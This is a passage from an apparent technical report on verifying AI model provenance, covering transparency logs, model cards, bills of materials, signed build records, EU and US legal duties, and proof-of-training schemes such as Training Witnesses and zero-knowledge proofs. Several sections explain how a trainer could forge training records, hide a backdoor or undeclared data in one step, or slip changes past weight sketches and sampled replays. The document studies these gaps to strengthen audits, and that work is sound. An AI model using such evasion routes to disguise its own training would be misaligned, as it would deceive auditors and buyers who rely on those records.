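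Stolen keys are harder to deal with, and the SCITT standard does not specify how to revoke them. If someone steals the log's own key, the operator may cut the log back to the point before the theft and issue new receipts. A customer who saved a root from after that point cannot distinguish this repair from tampering, so the operator needs another channel to explain it.

Publishers can leave some or all of their statements out of the log. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise consumers not to accept a statement unless they can find a receipt for it from a service they trust. Someone who downloads models can apply this strictly by hashing each file and refusing to run it without a logged record. Customers of a hosted model can't do this because they have no file to hash. If OpenAI had logged only new checkpoints in April 2025, the log would have included the faulty GPT-4o but not the system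 prompt that OpenAI changed on the Sunday night. Even a complete log helps only if the provider runs the listed version, and checking that requires evidence from the running system.

A log will accept a false record if the signature is valid and the record meets the admission rules. But the publisher can't withdraw the record afterwards, and anyone who later discovers that it is false has signed evidence of who published it.

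### Models with several parents

Tern's history is a single line in which each version has one parent, but many models have a more complicated ancestry. Developers merge checkpoints by averaging their weights, and distil models by training a smaller "student" to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Cesarano and Monperrus note that a merged model inherits separately from every model that went into it, and a distilled model inherits from both its teacher and the data used to imitate it. In their view, the main frameworks for signed build records, in-toto and SLSA, cannot represent this kind of ancestry because they describe steps with one parent and a repeatable result.

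Adding more parent hashes to a transition record is easy, but a buyer then has to follow every branch. If Larkfield merged four models, each with five earlier versions and no ancestors in common, a buyer would have 24 ancestors to check, compared with six for a model with one such parent. The branches may also belong to different companies, some of which publish nothing. If the teacher is a hosted model, the student's developer has no weights to hash and can record only a name. Some developers will not want to record even the name. Sharif mentions a case from February 2026 in which three AI laboratories created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract a leading model's capabilities.

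Ancestry also matters when someone finds a fault in a dataset or other component and needs to know which models were built with it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than a thousand confirmed instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could automate the withdrawal because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it.

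Another advantage of software lineage is that other people can often repeat the work. If a program's build is reproducible, anyone can compile the published source code and compare hashes, and a mismatch suggests tampering. But training a model twice with the same data, code and machines usually gives different weights. One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can vary between runs, and the differences compound over millions of training steps.

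If a record states that Tern 2.4 was fine-tuned from Tern 2.3, and an auditor repeats the fine-tuning and gets a different hash, the auditor can't tell from the mismatch whether the record is true. The mismatch would look the same if an attacker had planted a backdoor during training. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest separating repeatable steps, such as data preparation and quantization, from training. An auditor could then check the repeatable steps by hash and would need other evidence only for the training. Merging by averaging may count as a repeatable step, even though it involves several parents, if the developer records the exact software and settings. Missing details at first kept Liu and Tsai from reproducing most of their quantized files, and they would cause the same problem with merges.

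## Training and change records, and which of them the law requires

Larkfield's record 7 includes the hash c3f8…, which commits the company to one training record for Tern 2.4. The training record's format and author determine what a buyer can learn from it. Developers mostly use model cards, AI bills of materials and signed build statements, and a buyer may find all three for a single model.

### What each document contains

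A model card is a short description of a model for human readers, typically covering its intended uses, test results and known limitations. The developer writes it, and usually nobody else vouches for it. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes such cards as "self-declared statements rather than verifiable evidence".

The cards are often incomplete too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size, its architecture and the models it derives from. Large developers also publish system cards, which describe the safeguards around a model and the results of safety tests. Both kinds of card usually describe one release, so a buyer may have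 to compare two cards line by line to learn what an update changed.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the datasets, base models, libraries and settings that went into a model. The two main formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the software security foundation OWASP, began as inventories for ordinary programs. SPDX 3.0 can link a model to the datasets used to train and test it. CycloneDX can include a model card and has a "pedigree" field for a component's ancestors, where Larkfield could list Tern 2.3.

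These formats specify where information goes, but they don't ensure that it is accurate. ALOHA, for example, compiles bills of materials for Hugging Face models from information already on the site. This saves work, but as Vandendriessche and colleagues point out, ALOHA never monitors the training, so it can't detect a substituted model or an unreported processing step. Few people use these inventories. In a survey that Vandendriessche and colleagues cite, only about half of the respondents were familiar with bills of materials even for ordinary software.

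A signed build statement records a particular job. Under in-toto, an open framework for such statements, the project's owner signs a layout that lists the expected steps and who may sign for each. The person or automated system that carries out a step then signs a link file containing hashes of all the step's inputs and outputs.

For Tern 2.4, the link file for data cleaning might list a finished dataset with the hash e41a…. The link file for fine-tuning should then list e41a… among its inputs, along with the files of Tern 2.3. The verifier can detect a mismatch if the fine-tuning file lists a different dataset, but not if it lists e41a… and the engineer used something else.

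SLSA, a related framework, grades how well the build system protects these statements. At build level 1, a statement only has to exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to sign it, and level 3 requires the platform to isolate jobs from each other and prevent them from accessing its signing key. A high level is evidence that nobody forged the statement, but not that the training data were lawful or suitable.

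### AIBoMGen: a platform that signs what it ran

AIBoMGen combines these formats in a working prototype. An engineer submits a starting model, a dataset and training settings through a restricted interface. The platform itself then runs the training in an isolated container. It hashes the inputs and outputs, records the settings and software environment, and produces a signed in-toto link file and a signed CycloneDX bill of materials.

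The platform signs everything with a single key pair and gives verifiers the public key. It offers them four checks:

1. For a bill of materials, it checks the format, the signature and the link file that the bill refers to.
2. For a link file alone, it checks the signature and whether the recorded steps follow the expected layout.
3. For a link file and one other file, such as the model, it hashes that file and compares the result with the recorded hash.
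4. For everything a link file mentions, it fetches the stored copies, hashes them and reports any that have changed.

A customer who holds the model can run the third check on it, but not on a confidential dataset. The fourth check covers the dataset without revealing it, but the customer must trust the platform to hash its stored copy and report the result honestly.

The engineer can't open a remote terminal or submit a custom training script, because code running inside the job could falsify the record. So far the platform supports only classification and regression on tables and images, using the TensorFlow library, so Larkfield couldn't use it to fine-tune a language model. Vandendriessche and colleagues call it a proof of concept and say it is not ready for production.

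Record-keeping added little time in their tests. Producing the bill of materials took about 0.4 seconds, however long the training lasted. That was 2.9% of the total time for a 13.5-second job and under 0.2% for a 231-second job. The tests ran on one machine with a consumer graphics card, and hashing the files of a large language model would take far longer.

The security evidence is weaker because the paper describes possible attacks and the defences against each but gives no results from attempts to break in. It acknowledges that the platform would accept a poisoned dataset in a valid format, and that an attacker who escaped from the container or stole the signing key could undermine the records. The platform doesn't yet link the bills of materials for successive versions, so a buyer would still need something like Larkfield's chain of transition records.

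### What a signature adds to a training record

| Kind of record | Example | Who could falsify it | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared by the developer | A model card, or a bill of materials filled in by hand | The developer | Read it and ask for supporting evidence |
| Signed by the system that ran the job | AIBoMGen's bill of materials | Anyone who controls the system or its key | Verify the signature and hashes, and decide whether to trust the operator |
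| Checkable by recomputation | A quantization record with every setting and software version | Nobody, without a repeat exposing it | Repeat the step and compare hashes |

If Larkfield signs its own model card, the card is still only a declaration. A signature provides stronger evidence only if the signer observed the job and the developer cannot control what the signer records.

Even then, the record of which dataset went into the model can be trusted only if the signer is honest and the signer's machines are secure. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore argue that in-toto and SLSA move the gap in verification from the model to the signer without closing it.

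Their example from ordinary software is LiteLLM, a program that many companies use to connect to AI models. Early in 2026, attackers got into its build pipeline through a compromised dependency and published a release that stole cloud credentials and other secrets. A compromised pipeline can insert malicious code and still issue valid signatures, because it is the system that built the release. A compromised training platform could likewise issue a valid signature for a backdoored model.

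Moving trust to a platform can still help, because a buyer may find it easier to assess one well-audited platform than a hundred developers, especially if the platform earns nothing from selling the models. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. If Larkfield ran the platform itself, the signature might protect customers from a careless or rogue employee, but not from Larkfield.

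Recomputation removes the need to trust the signer, but training rarely gives the same weights twice, so checking it requires other kinds of proof.

### What the law requires

The European, Californian and New York laws specify what developers must document, but they don't require a signed, hash-linked history. They also differ in who may read the documents.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who sees the record | What an ordinary customer can get |
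|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Offering the model in the EU; the documents must stay up to date | Authorities on request; companies that build on the model receive a separate set | A public summary of the training content |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet in application) | Putting the system on the market, and later substantial modifications | Authorities and, for some systems, an outside assessor | Instructions for use, if the customer is deploying the system |
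| California SB 53 | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | The report, possibly with redactions |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | The report |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits of large frontier developers, from 2028 | The independent auditor | Whatever the developer publishes or agrees to share |
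| FDA change control plan | A manufacturer's request for advance approval of changes to a medical device | The FDA | A public summary and the device's labelling |

### The EU AI Act

The Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025, with penalties possible from 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under Article 53, the developer must document the model's training and testing for the authorities and publish a summary of the training content. It must also give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Developers of open-source models don't have to provide the documents for authorities or for these companies, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

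A company that builds a support tool on a hosted model can ask the model's developer for documents that a person using the finished tool can't. The developer has to keep these documents up to date, but Article 53 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a public list of changes.

Developers who modify someone else's general-purpose model can become its legal provider, with duties of their own. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs, so most companies that fine-tune a large model will not become its provider.

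The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. These systems need a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a *substantial modification*. A change after release is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects whether the system complies or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified and assessed in advance don't count as substantial.

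For many high-risk systems, the provider does the assessment itself. Its records of planned changes therefore help determine whether an update needs a new assessment, so regulators have reason to check when the provider wrote them. A timestamped entry in a transparency log would be good evidence of the date.

A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider under Article 25 of the Act and take on the provider's duties. The original provider must then generally cooperate and supply the information the new provider needs. Component suppliers must also agree in writing what information and help they will provide. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, adds fines for breaking either rule. A buyer who plans to adapt a system can use both rules in negotiations.

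The same regulation postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices. National Law Review warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause in European AI regulation, and the duties for general-purpose models already apply.

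Systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Act's recitals treat a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. To rely on the exemption, a supplier needs to show which version it was selling on that date and what it has changed since. A product name alone isn't enough. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age.

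Once the duties apply, market surveillance authorities can demand the full technical documentation. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can obtain it through those authorities if they need it for their work. A company that deploys the system gets instructions for use, which must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and any changes planned in advance. Neither the company nor the people affected by the system's decisions have a general right to the training records.

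### American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer, so updates could push a model over that threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that before deploying a new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish a report stating what outputs the model produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

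Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must publish a safety framework and review it every year. According to National Law Review, they must also publish any material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days. Customers can therefore see when a company changes its safety policy, but they may not learn from these disclosures that the model has changed.

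The law does not define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is big enough to require a new report. A company that considers an update minor, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, might conclude that no new report is required, even for a model above the threshold. A buyer should read the developer's criteria before taking the lack of a new report to mean that nothing important has changed.

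Another California law applies to much smaller models. According to CalMatters, anyone who releases or substantially modifies a generative AI system for Californians must post documentation about its training data. This law does define substantial modification, which includes any update that materially changes how the system functions or performs, including through retraining or fine-tuning. If Larkfield sold Tern to the public in California, it might have to post this documentation for version 2.4, even though Tern is far below SB 53's threshold. But the law requires only a high-level summary, which a buyer can't check against the data.

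New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law after amendments in March 2026. Developers' frameworks must again explain when a modification is large enough to require disclosure (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The report must also give the public a way to contact the developer (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*), so customers will at least have somewhere to send questions about an update.

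Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the RAISE Act's definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models. A hosting company that offers a quantized copy of an open-weight model will therefore probably owe its customers no report under the Act. The original developer may not know about the copy. According to the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), if an unaffiliated company has modified the model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows.

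New York's lawmakers dropped a third-party audit requirement from the final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and SB 53 doesn't require such audits either. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. A buyer should ask which versions an audit covered, because a yearly check can miss several updates.

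### Changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain changes to an AI medical device in advance. A manufacturer requests this by including a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell the device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the protocol. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

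The plan is the closest legal counterpart to the release rule in Tern's record. The manufacturer has to set the standard for an acceptable update before seeing the results, and the FDA reviews that standard. The FDA sees the whole plan. For everyone else, the guidance recommends a public summary and labelling that tells users about the changes. A hospital that wants the full protocol or the test results for a particular update has to ask the manufacturer.

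### What providers publish about updates

Most customers depend on what providers choose to publish. Wan and colleagues gave the 13 companies an average of 40.69 points out of 100. The average in the 2024 index was 58, but the two aren't directly comparable because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and some of the others had become stricter. Some companies did withdraw information, though. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025.

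All 13 companies published a changelog, but six (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Without such a protocol, a customer may read that a model has improved but not know whether the model name in their software now refers to the new version. In 2024, Amazon promised to notify customers of new versions of its Titan text models and give them time to migrate. In 2025, it published no versioning protocol for its newer Nova models, though its Bedrock service showed each model's lifecycle stage.

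Some providers offer dated snapshots for customers who don't want automatic updates. In OpenAI's API, for example, "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" named one release, while OpenAI could point the plain name "gpt-4o" to a newer one. Customers can partly test for themselves whether a dated name always leads to the same system.

Providers eventually retire snapshots, so they also publish retirement notices. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That November, it also committed to keeping the weights of such models for as long as the company exists. Someone could therefore, in principle, re-examine an old version after a dispute, but customers have no right to run it.

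Business customers may be able to get more information. IBM, which scored 95, and the other two highest-scoring companies all focus on business customers. Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers need more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products.

Partnership on AI, which reviewed 13 providers for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private over public disclosure. That may suit a regulator, but a customer who needs to know what changed in Tern 2.4 will probably need a contract that grants access to the training record. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend contracts that tie a version to a cryptographic commitment to what the provider serves, so that the provider can't quietly change what the version name refers to.

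## Checking that training ran as recorded

If Larkfield gives an auditor the weights of Tern 2.4 and the training record whose hash is c3f8…, the auditor can confirm that neither has changed since Larkfield signed them, but not that the recorded data and steps produced those weights. Repeating the training would cost as much as the original run and would rarely produce weights with the same hash.

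Developers can make reruns match by using slower software routines that fix the order in which GPUs add numbers. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) puts the slowdown at 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs. The auditor would still have to pay for a second run, so researchers have looked for ways to repeat only a small part of the training, or none of it.

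### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. The trainer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used between them. The verifier loads one checkpoint, replays the steps that lead to the next, and compares the result with the saved copy. Honest reruns differ slightly, so the verifier has to accept any result that is close enough.

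In 2022, other researchers showed that someone who had only the finished weights could forge a training record by inventing the intermediate checkpoints, then adjusting the training examples until each replay landed within the permitted distance. Storage is also a problem, because each checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 GB, and 100 of them take up about 81 TB.

In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, in which the trainer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, code and checkpoints. The trainer also commits to the random seed in advance, so that it can't pick a convenient starting point afterwards. The verifier can replay parts of the run, and can also use a check that takes less compute. For a short time after training on a text, a model predicts it better than similar text it has never seen. The verifier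 tests whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data listed just before it in the transcript.

This method checks for the trace that declared data usually leave, which will be missing if the trainer never used those data. Secretly adding other data does not remove that trace, and in tests by Liu and Sharma, the method could not reliably detect such additions. A buyer worried about undeclared data most needs to find these additions.

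### How Training Witnesses records a step

Liu and Sharma's own system, Training Witnesses, writes a record of every training step instead of saving full checkpoints. Each step starts from the current weights, a batch of data and the optimizer state, which is the set of running totals that the training algorithm keeps from earlier steps. It produces new weights and a new state. Recording software on the trainer's machine does the following:

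1. Before the step, it commits to the weights, the optimizer state and the batch.
2. After the step, it commits to the new weights and the new state.
3. It computes a random-looking number between 0 and 1 from these commitments, the previous record and a one-time value registered with the verifier. If the number is 0.01 or less, it selects the step for replay.
4. For a selected step, it runs the declared training program again on the same inputs and compares the results.
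5. When the trainer wants to release a checkpoint, it adds a hash of the whole checkpoint and a few sampled weights.

The trainer must commit to each step's result before learning whether the software will replay that step. A trainer who gets caught cannot quietly start again, because the verifier allows one attempt per one-time value and treats an abandoned run as a failure. The records form a hash chain, like Larkfield's transition records, and the software signs each record with a new key.

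The chain also includes a hash of the training program. The system limits the program's size because a trainer could otherwise hide an entire undeclared dataset inside it.

Recording every weight at every step would be slow, so the software first reduces the weights to a much smaller set of numbers, called a sketch. It multiplies each row of weights by fixed, randomly chosen vectors and hashes the results. For example, the row (1, 2, 3) and the vector (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) give a sketch of 2/3 + 4/3 + 1 = 3. If someone changes the first weight to 2, the sketch becomes 3⅔, which reveals the change. However, the row (2, 1, 3) also gives 3, so someone can alter two weights together without changing the sketch.

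Each additional random vector makes it harder to hide a change from the sketch. Liu and Sharma prove that with ten vectors, a hidden change must alter at least 11 weights in every row it touches. They also attacked the sketch of a 100-million-parameter model by searching for weights that changed the model's answers to chosen texts but kept the sketch almost the same. The sketch revealed every attempt they report, even when they restricted the changes to directions that it should not, in theory, detect.

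### Searching the record for a text

The software also stores a fingerprint of every fixed-length sequence of consecutive tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) in the training data. A verifier who has a passage can compute its fingerprints and search for them. The verifier can use an inclusion query to check whether the trainer used a passage, such as a question from a public test, or an exclusion query to check whether a passage that the trainer claims to have withheld was absent.

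The search is similar in both cases, but a result of "absent" means little unless the record lists all the data, so a check for excluded data depends on the replays to catch undeclared training. Liu and Sharma claim protection against false statements that data was excluded only when the verifier can see the training data as well as the model. For a verifier who has only the final weights, they claim protection against undeclared additions, such as leaked test questions. The fingerprints match only identical text, so they would miss a paraphrase or translation of a banned document.

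### How many bad steps the replays catch

Suppose the software replays each step with probability 1%, and a replay always detects a bad step. One bad step then goes undetected with probability 0.99, and *k* bad steps all go undetected with probability 0.99ᵏ.

| Bad steps in the run | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 460 | 99% |

A trainer who mixes undeclared data throughout a training run is likely to be caught. When Liu and Sharma spread altered data evenly over a run, they caught nearly every attack that used as much data as earlier research had found necessary to poison a model.

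A single bad step is much harder to catch and could do a lot of damage. A trainer could spend a week fine-tuning a copy of the model on undeclared data, then present the resulting weights as the outcome of one ordinary step. With a 1% replay rate, this would go undetected 99 times out of 100. At a 10% rate, 44 bad steps are enough to give a 99% chance of detection, down from 460, but a single one still goes undetected nine times out of ten. To catch it with 99% probability, the software would have to replay 99% of the steps, which takes about as much compute as training the model a second time.

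A replay can also miss a bad step. It compares the sketches, the full optimizer states and one randomly chosen weight. If a change leaves the sketch and the optimizer state correct, only the weight comparison can reveal it. When such a change affects 11 of 2 billion weights, the chance of detecting it is 11 in 2 billion, even after the software has selected the right step. The mathematical guarantee must allow for this worst case, so it is far weaker than the table suggests. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, though, changes that escaped the sketch had almost no effect on the model's output.

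### What the recording costs, and who has to be trusted

Liu and Sharma trained the largest model in their tests, which had 2 billion parameters, on two GPUs with a 1% replay rate. Training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. In a short test on a 100-million-parameter model, recording did not change the training results at all.

The replays happen on the trainer's own machine, so the verifier needs a reason to trust the software that reports them. Liu and Sharma rely on a component called the attestor, which measures the rest of the system and produces the cryptographic keys. They distribute it as an obfuscated program, one made deliberately hard to read or alter. They assume that the trainer can't imitate it, extract its code or modify it without invalidating the record. If that assumption fails, a trainer could sign a record of a run that never happened.

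The evidence for the assumption is thin. Liu and Sharma gave the software to Kimi K3, an AI model from Moonshot, and asked it to forge a record. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not conduct a full professional security audit, and a developer with a valuable model to disguise could try for longer, with experts and a stronger model. Their mathematical proof assumes that the attestor comes with a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, which is safer but slower than using the obfuscated version.

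The record also starts from a given checkpoint, which the verifier must have. If Larkfield used the system for Tern 2.4, the record could cover the fine-tuning from Tern 2.3 but not how Tern 2.3 was made. That may be enough for a customer who accepted the earlier version and only wants to check the update.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a cryptographic proof, the verifier wouldn't have to trust software on the trainer's machine. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that checking such a proof usually takes much less computing than repeating the computation. A zero-knowledge proof also hides private inputs, such as the weights and the training data. Allen and colleagues warn that people often use "zero-knowledge" for proofs that are merely short, so a developer with confidential data should ask whether a product hides it.

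The trainer typically produces a proof by translating the computation into a very large set of equations in whole-number arithmetic, then showing that it has a solution to all of them, without revealing the solution. Training needs more equations than answering a question does, because each training step also calculates how to adjust every weight (backpropagation) and adjusts it.

Kaizen, a 2024 system by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, proves that the training steps were carried out correctly. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days.

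Newer systems are faster mainly because they prove less.

| System | What the proof shows | Size tested | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLMPoT | A committed set of weights gets a stated score on texts that the auditor chose afterwards | 1.1–1.5 billion parameters; 13 billion | 41–59 seconds; 131 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |
| Verifiable fine-tuning | A declared procedure and a committed dataset turned a public model into the released one, by training an adapter | Small adapters (ranks 8 and 16), 2,048 tokens | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step | Under 0.2 seconds for the final proof |
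| ZKPROV | An authority signed the dataset's description, and the provider knows the difference between the base and the new weights | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters | 0.8–1.5 seconds | 0.4–1.1 seconds |

zkLLMPoT proves a model's test result but doesn't show how the trainer reached it, even though "PoT" stands for "proof of training". The trainer commits to the weights before seeing the auditor's texts, so it can't tune the model to them. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the length of the training run, because the proof doesn't cover the run. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations rather than a complete proof. Their method also uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, and this copy may not behave exactly like the original.

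The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to what a buyer of Tern 2.4 would want. It commits to the data sources, their licences and any quotas, proves each update to an adapter, and combines the proofs into one file of 4–6 MB. At the reported speed, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take 4.7 to 8.7 hours, which would be practical for a company.

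However, the system replaces some of the model's functions with approximations that are easier to prove, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2–3%. The paper also includes long passages on unrelated subjects, such as recognising gestures from Wi-Fi signals, which is a reason to wait until someone else reproduces its figures before relying on them.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) gives the weakest evidence about training. In its example, a hospital signs a description of a dataset, and a provider fine-tunes a model on the dataset. The provider subtracts the old weights from the new ones and combines the difference with numbers derived from the signed description. It then proves that the signature is valid and that it did both calculations correctly. The paper describes the result as a guarantee that the dataset influenced the model.

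But a dishonest provider could obtain the hospital's signature, train on something else, and do the same calculations with the resulting weights, and every equation would still hold. The paper's security theorem doesn't rule this out, because under its definition a proof is forged only if the authority never signed the description. The proof also specifies a prompt and response but doesn't show that the model computed that response. Showing that requires a proof of inference.

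ZKPROV's timings need checking as well. Namazi and colleagues report timings for models with 8, 16 and 32 layers that match those for one, two and three datasets to a hundredth of a millisecond, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

### Whether proofs can cover the largest models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a working prototype for the largest models is about 36 months away and would add less than 10% to the cost of training. An earlier estimate they cite put the overhead at about 500,000 times. They propose to avoid most of this overhead by proving only random samples of the run, and by checking the arithmetic GPUs perform instead of an integer approximation of it.

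Before training, the developer would publish a single hash covering the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. At every step, it would publish Merkle roots of six intermediate results per layer. The auditor would install devices to hash the messages passing between the developer's machines. Without these devices, the developer could invent a consistent set of roots for a run that never took place. The auditor would later choose a step and some random entries from its intermediate results. The developer would recompute the step on its GPUs and prove only that the chosen entries matched the published roots and were computed correctly from their inputs.

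If the auditor checks 4,605 random entries, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of all entries is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 1 in 10²⁰. If the error affects only one entry in a million, the same sample finds it less than 0.5% of the time. The auditor must also have picked the step where the error occurred, so this design, like Training Witnesses, has difficulty catching isolated cheating.

For a training run costing $100 million, the estimated overhead is $2–10 million, mostly for making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order. That range assumes a fairly simple way of dividing the work, but large runs often split each layer across several GPUs. The existing settings that make this repeatable reduce communication bandwidth by 64–89%. The estimate excludes this loss because it assumes that somebody will write better software.

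More fundamentally, nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with even a million parameters, according to the paper. This claim presumably covers only proofs of the GPUs' real arithmetic, since the paper also cites proofs for larger models that use whole-number approximations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call proving backpropagation the riskiest of their 13 open problems and say a fundamental obstacle would force them to rethink the protocol.

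The word "possible" in the paper's title is therefore a forecast. The paper makes a good case that the older cost estimates don't apply to every design, but a buyer can't yet get such a proof from a leading developer. The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many of the most capable models use both.

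### Moonshot's claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, in October 2026. The company said it had removed cyberattack-related material from the model's training to limit misuse (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The company's evidence is its own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The 9.5-point drop is consistent with Moonshot having removed some useful material, but it would look much the same if the filter had missed half of that material, or if Moonshot had trained the model to refuse some of the tasks. Outsiders would need the test and the uncut version to repeat the comparison.

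It is also unclear which training the claim covers. Maier (2026) concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning. If so, any cyberattack material in the base model's original data could still affect K3.1 Pro, however carefully Moonshot filtered the later training data. Outsiders can't look for that material because Moonshot published its method of collecting the K3 data but not the datasets, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

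To make the claim checkable, Moonshot would need to provide:

- **A fixed definition.** This could be a public classifier, or a written rule with examples, whose hash Moonshot logged before training. Otherwise it could decide afterwards what counted as "cyberattack-related".
- **A commitment to all the data.** A Merkle root should cover the base model's data as well as the later training. For reinforcement learning, it should include the tasks and the rules for rewarding answers, because a model can learn to hack from exercises without reading a single document about hacking.
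- **A record linking the data to the weights.** Step records with random replays would do this if they ended in the hash of the published checkpoint.
- **A search by somebody else.** An auditor could run the classifier over the committed data under a confidentiality agreement and sign the result.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a way to do the search without showing the auditor the data. The developer proves that it ran a public classifier on a random sample of the committed dataset and that the flagged share was below a limit. But a sample can't establish that the share is zero. If the classifier flags none of 10,000 random documents, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would flag fewer than about 0.03% of the whole dataset. In a dataset of a billion documents, that could still be about 300,000 flagged documents. Searching the full dataset avoids this problem but can still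 miss whatever the classifier fails to recognise.

No existing system could produce the complete record for a model like Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as the largest model in Liu and Sharma's tests. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues does not cover Kimi K3's mixture-of-experts architecture or the reinforcement learning on which its successor depends heavily.

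Someone with the weights can test whether the model predicts a known hacking guide well enough to suggest that it trained on the guide. But Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that such tests cannot reliably show whether a model trained on a particular text. For now, the most useful evidence Moonshot could offer is probably an outside auditor's signed report that names the filter, the training stages it covered, the dataset's Merkle root and the hash of the released weights. Buyers would still have to trust that this dataset produced those weights. Even if the exclusion was complete, the released model could still solve 81% of the exploitation tasks.

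## Checking properties by structural certificate

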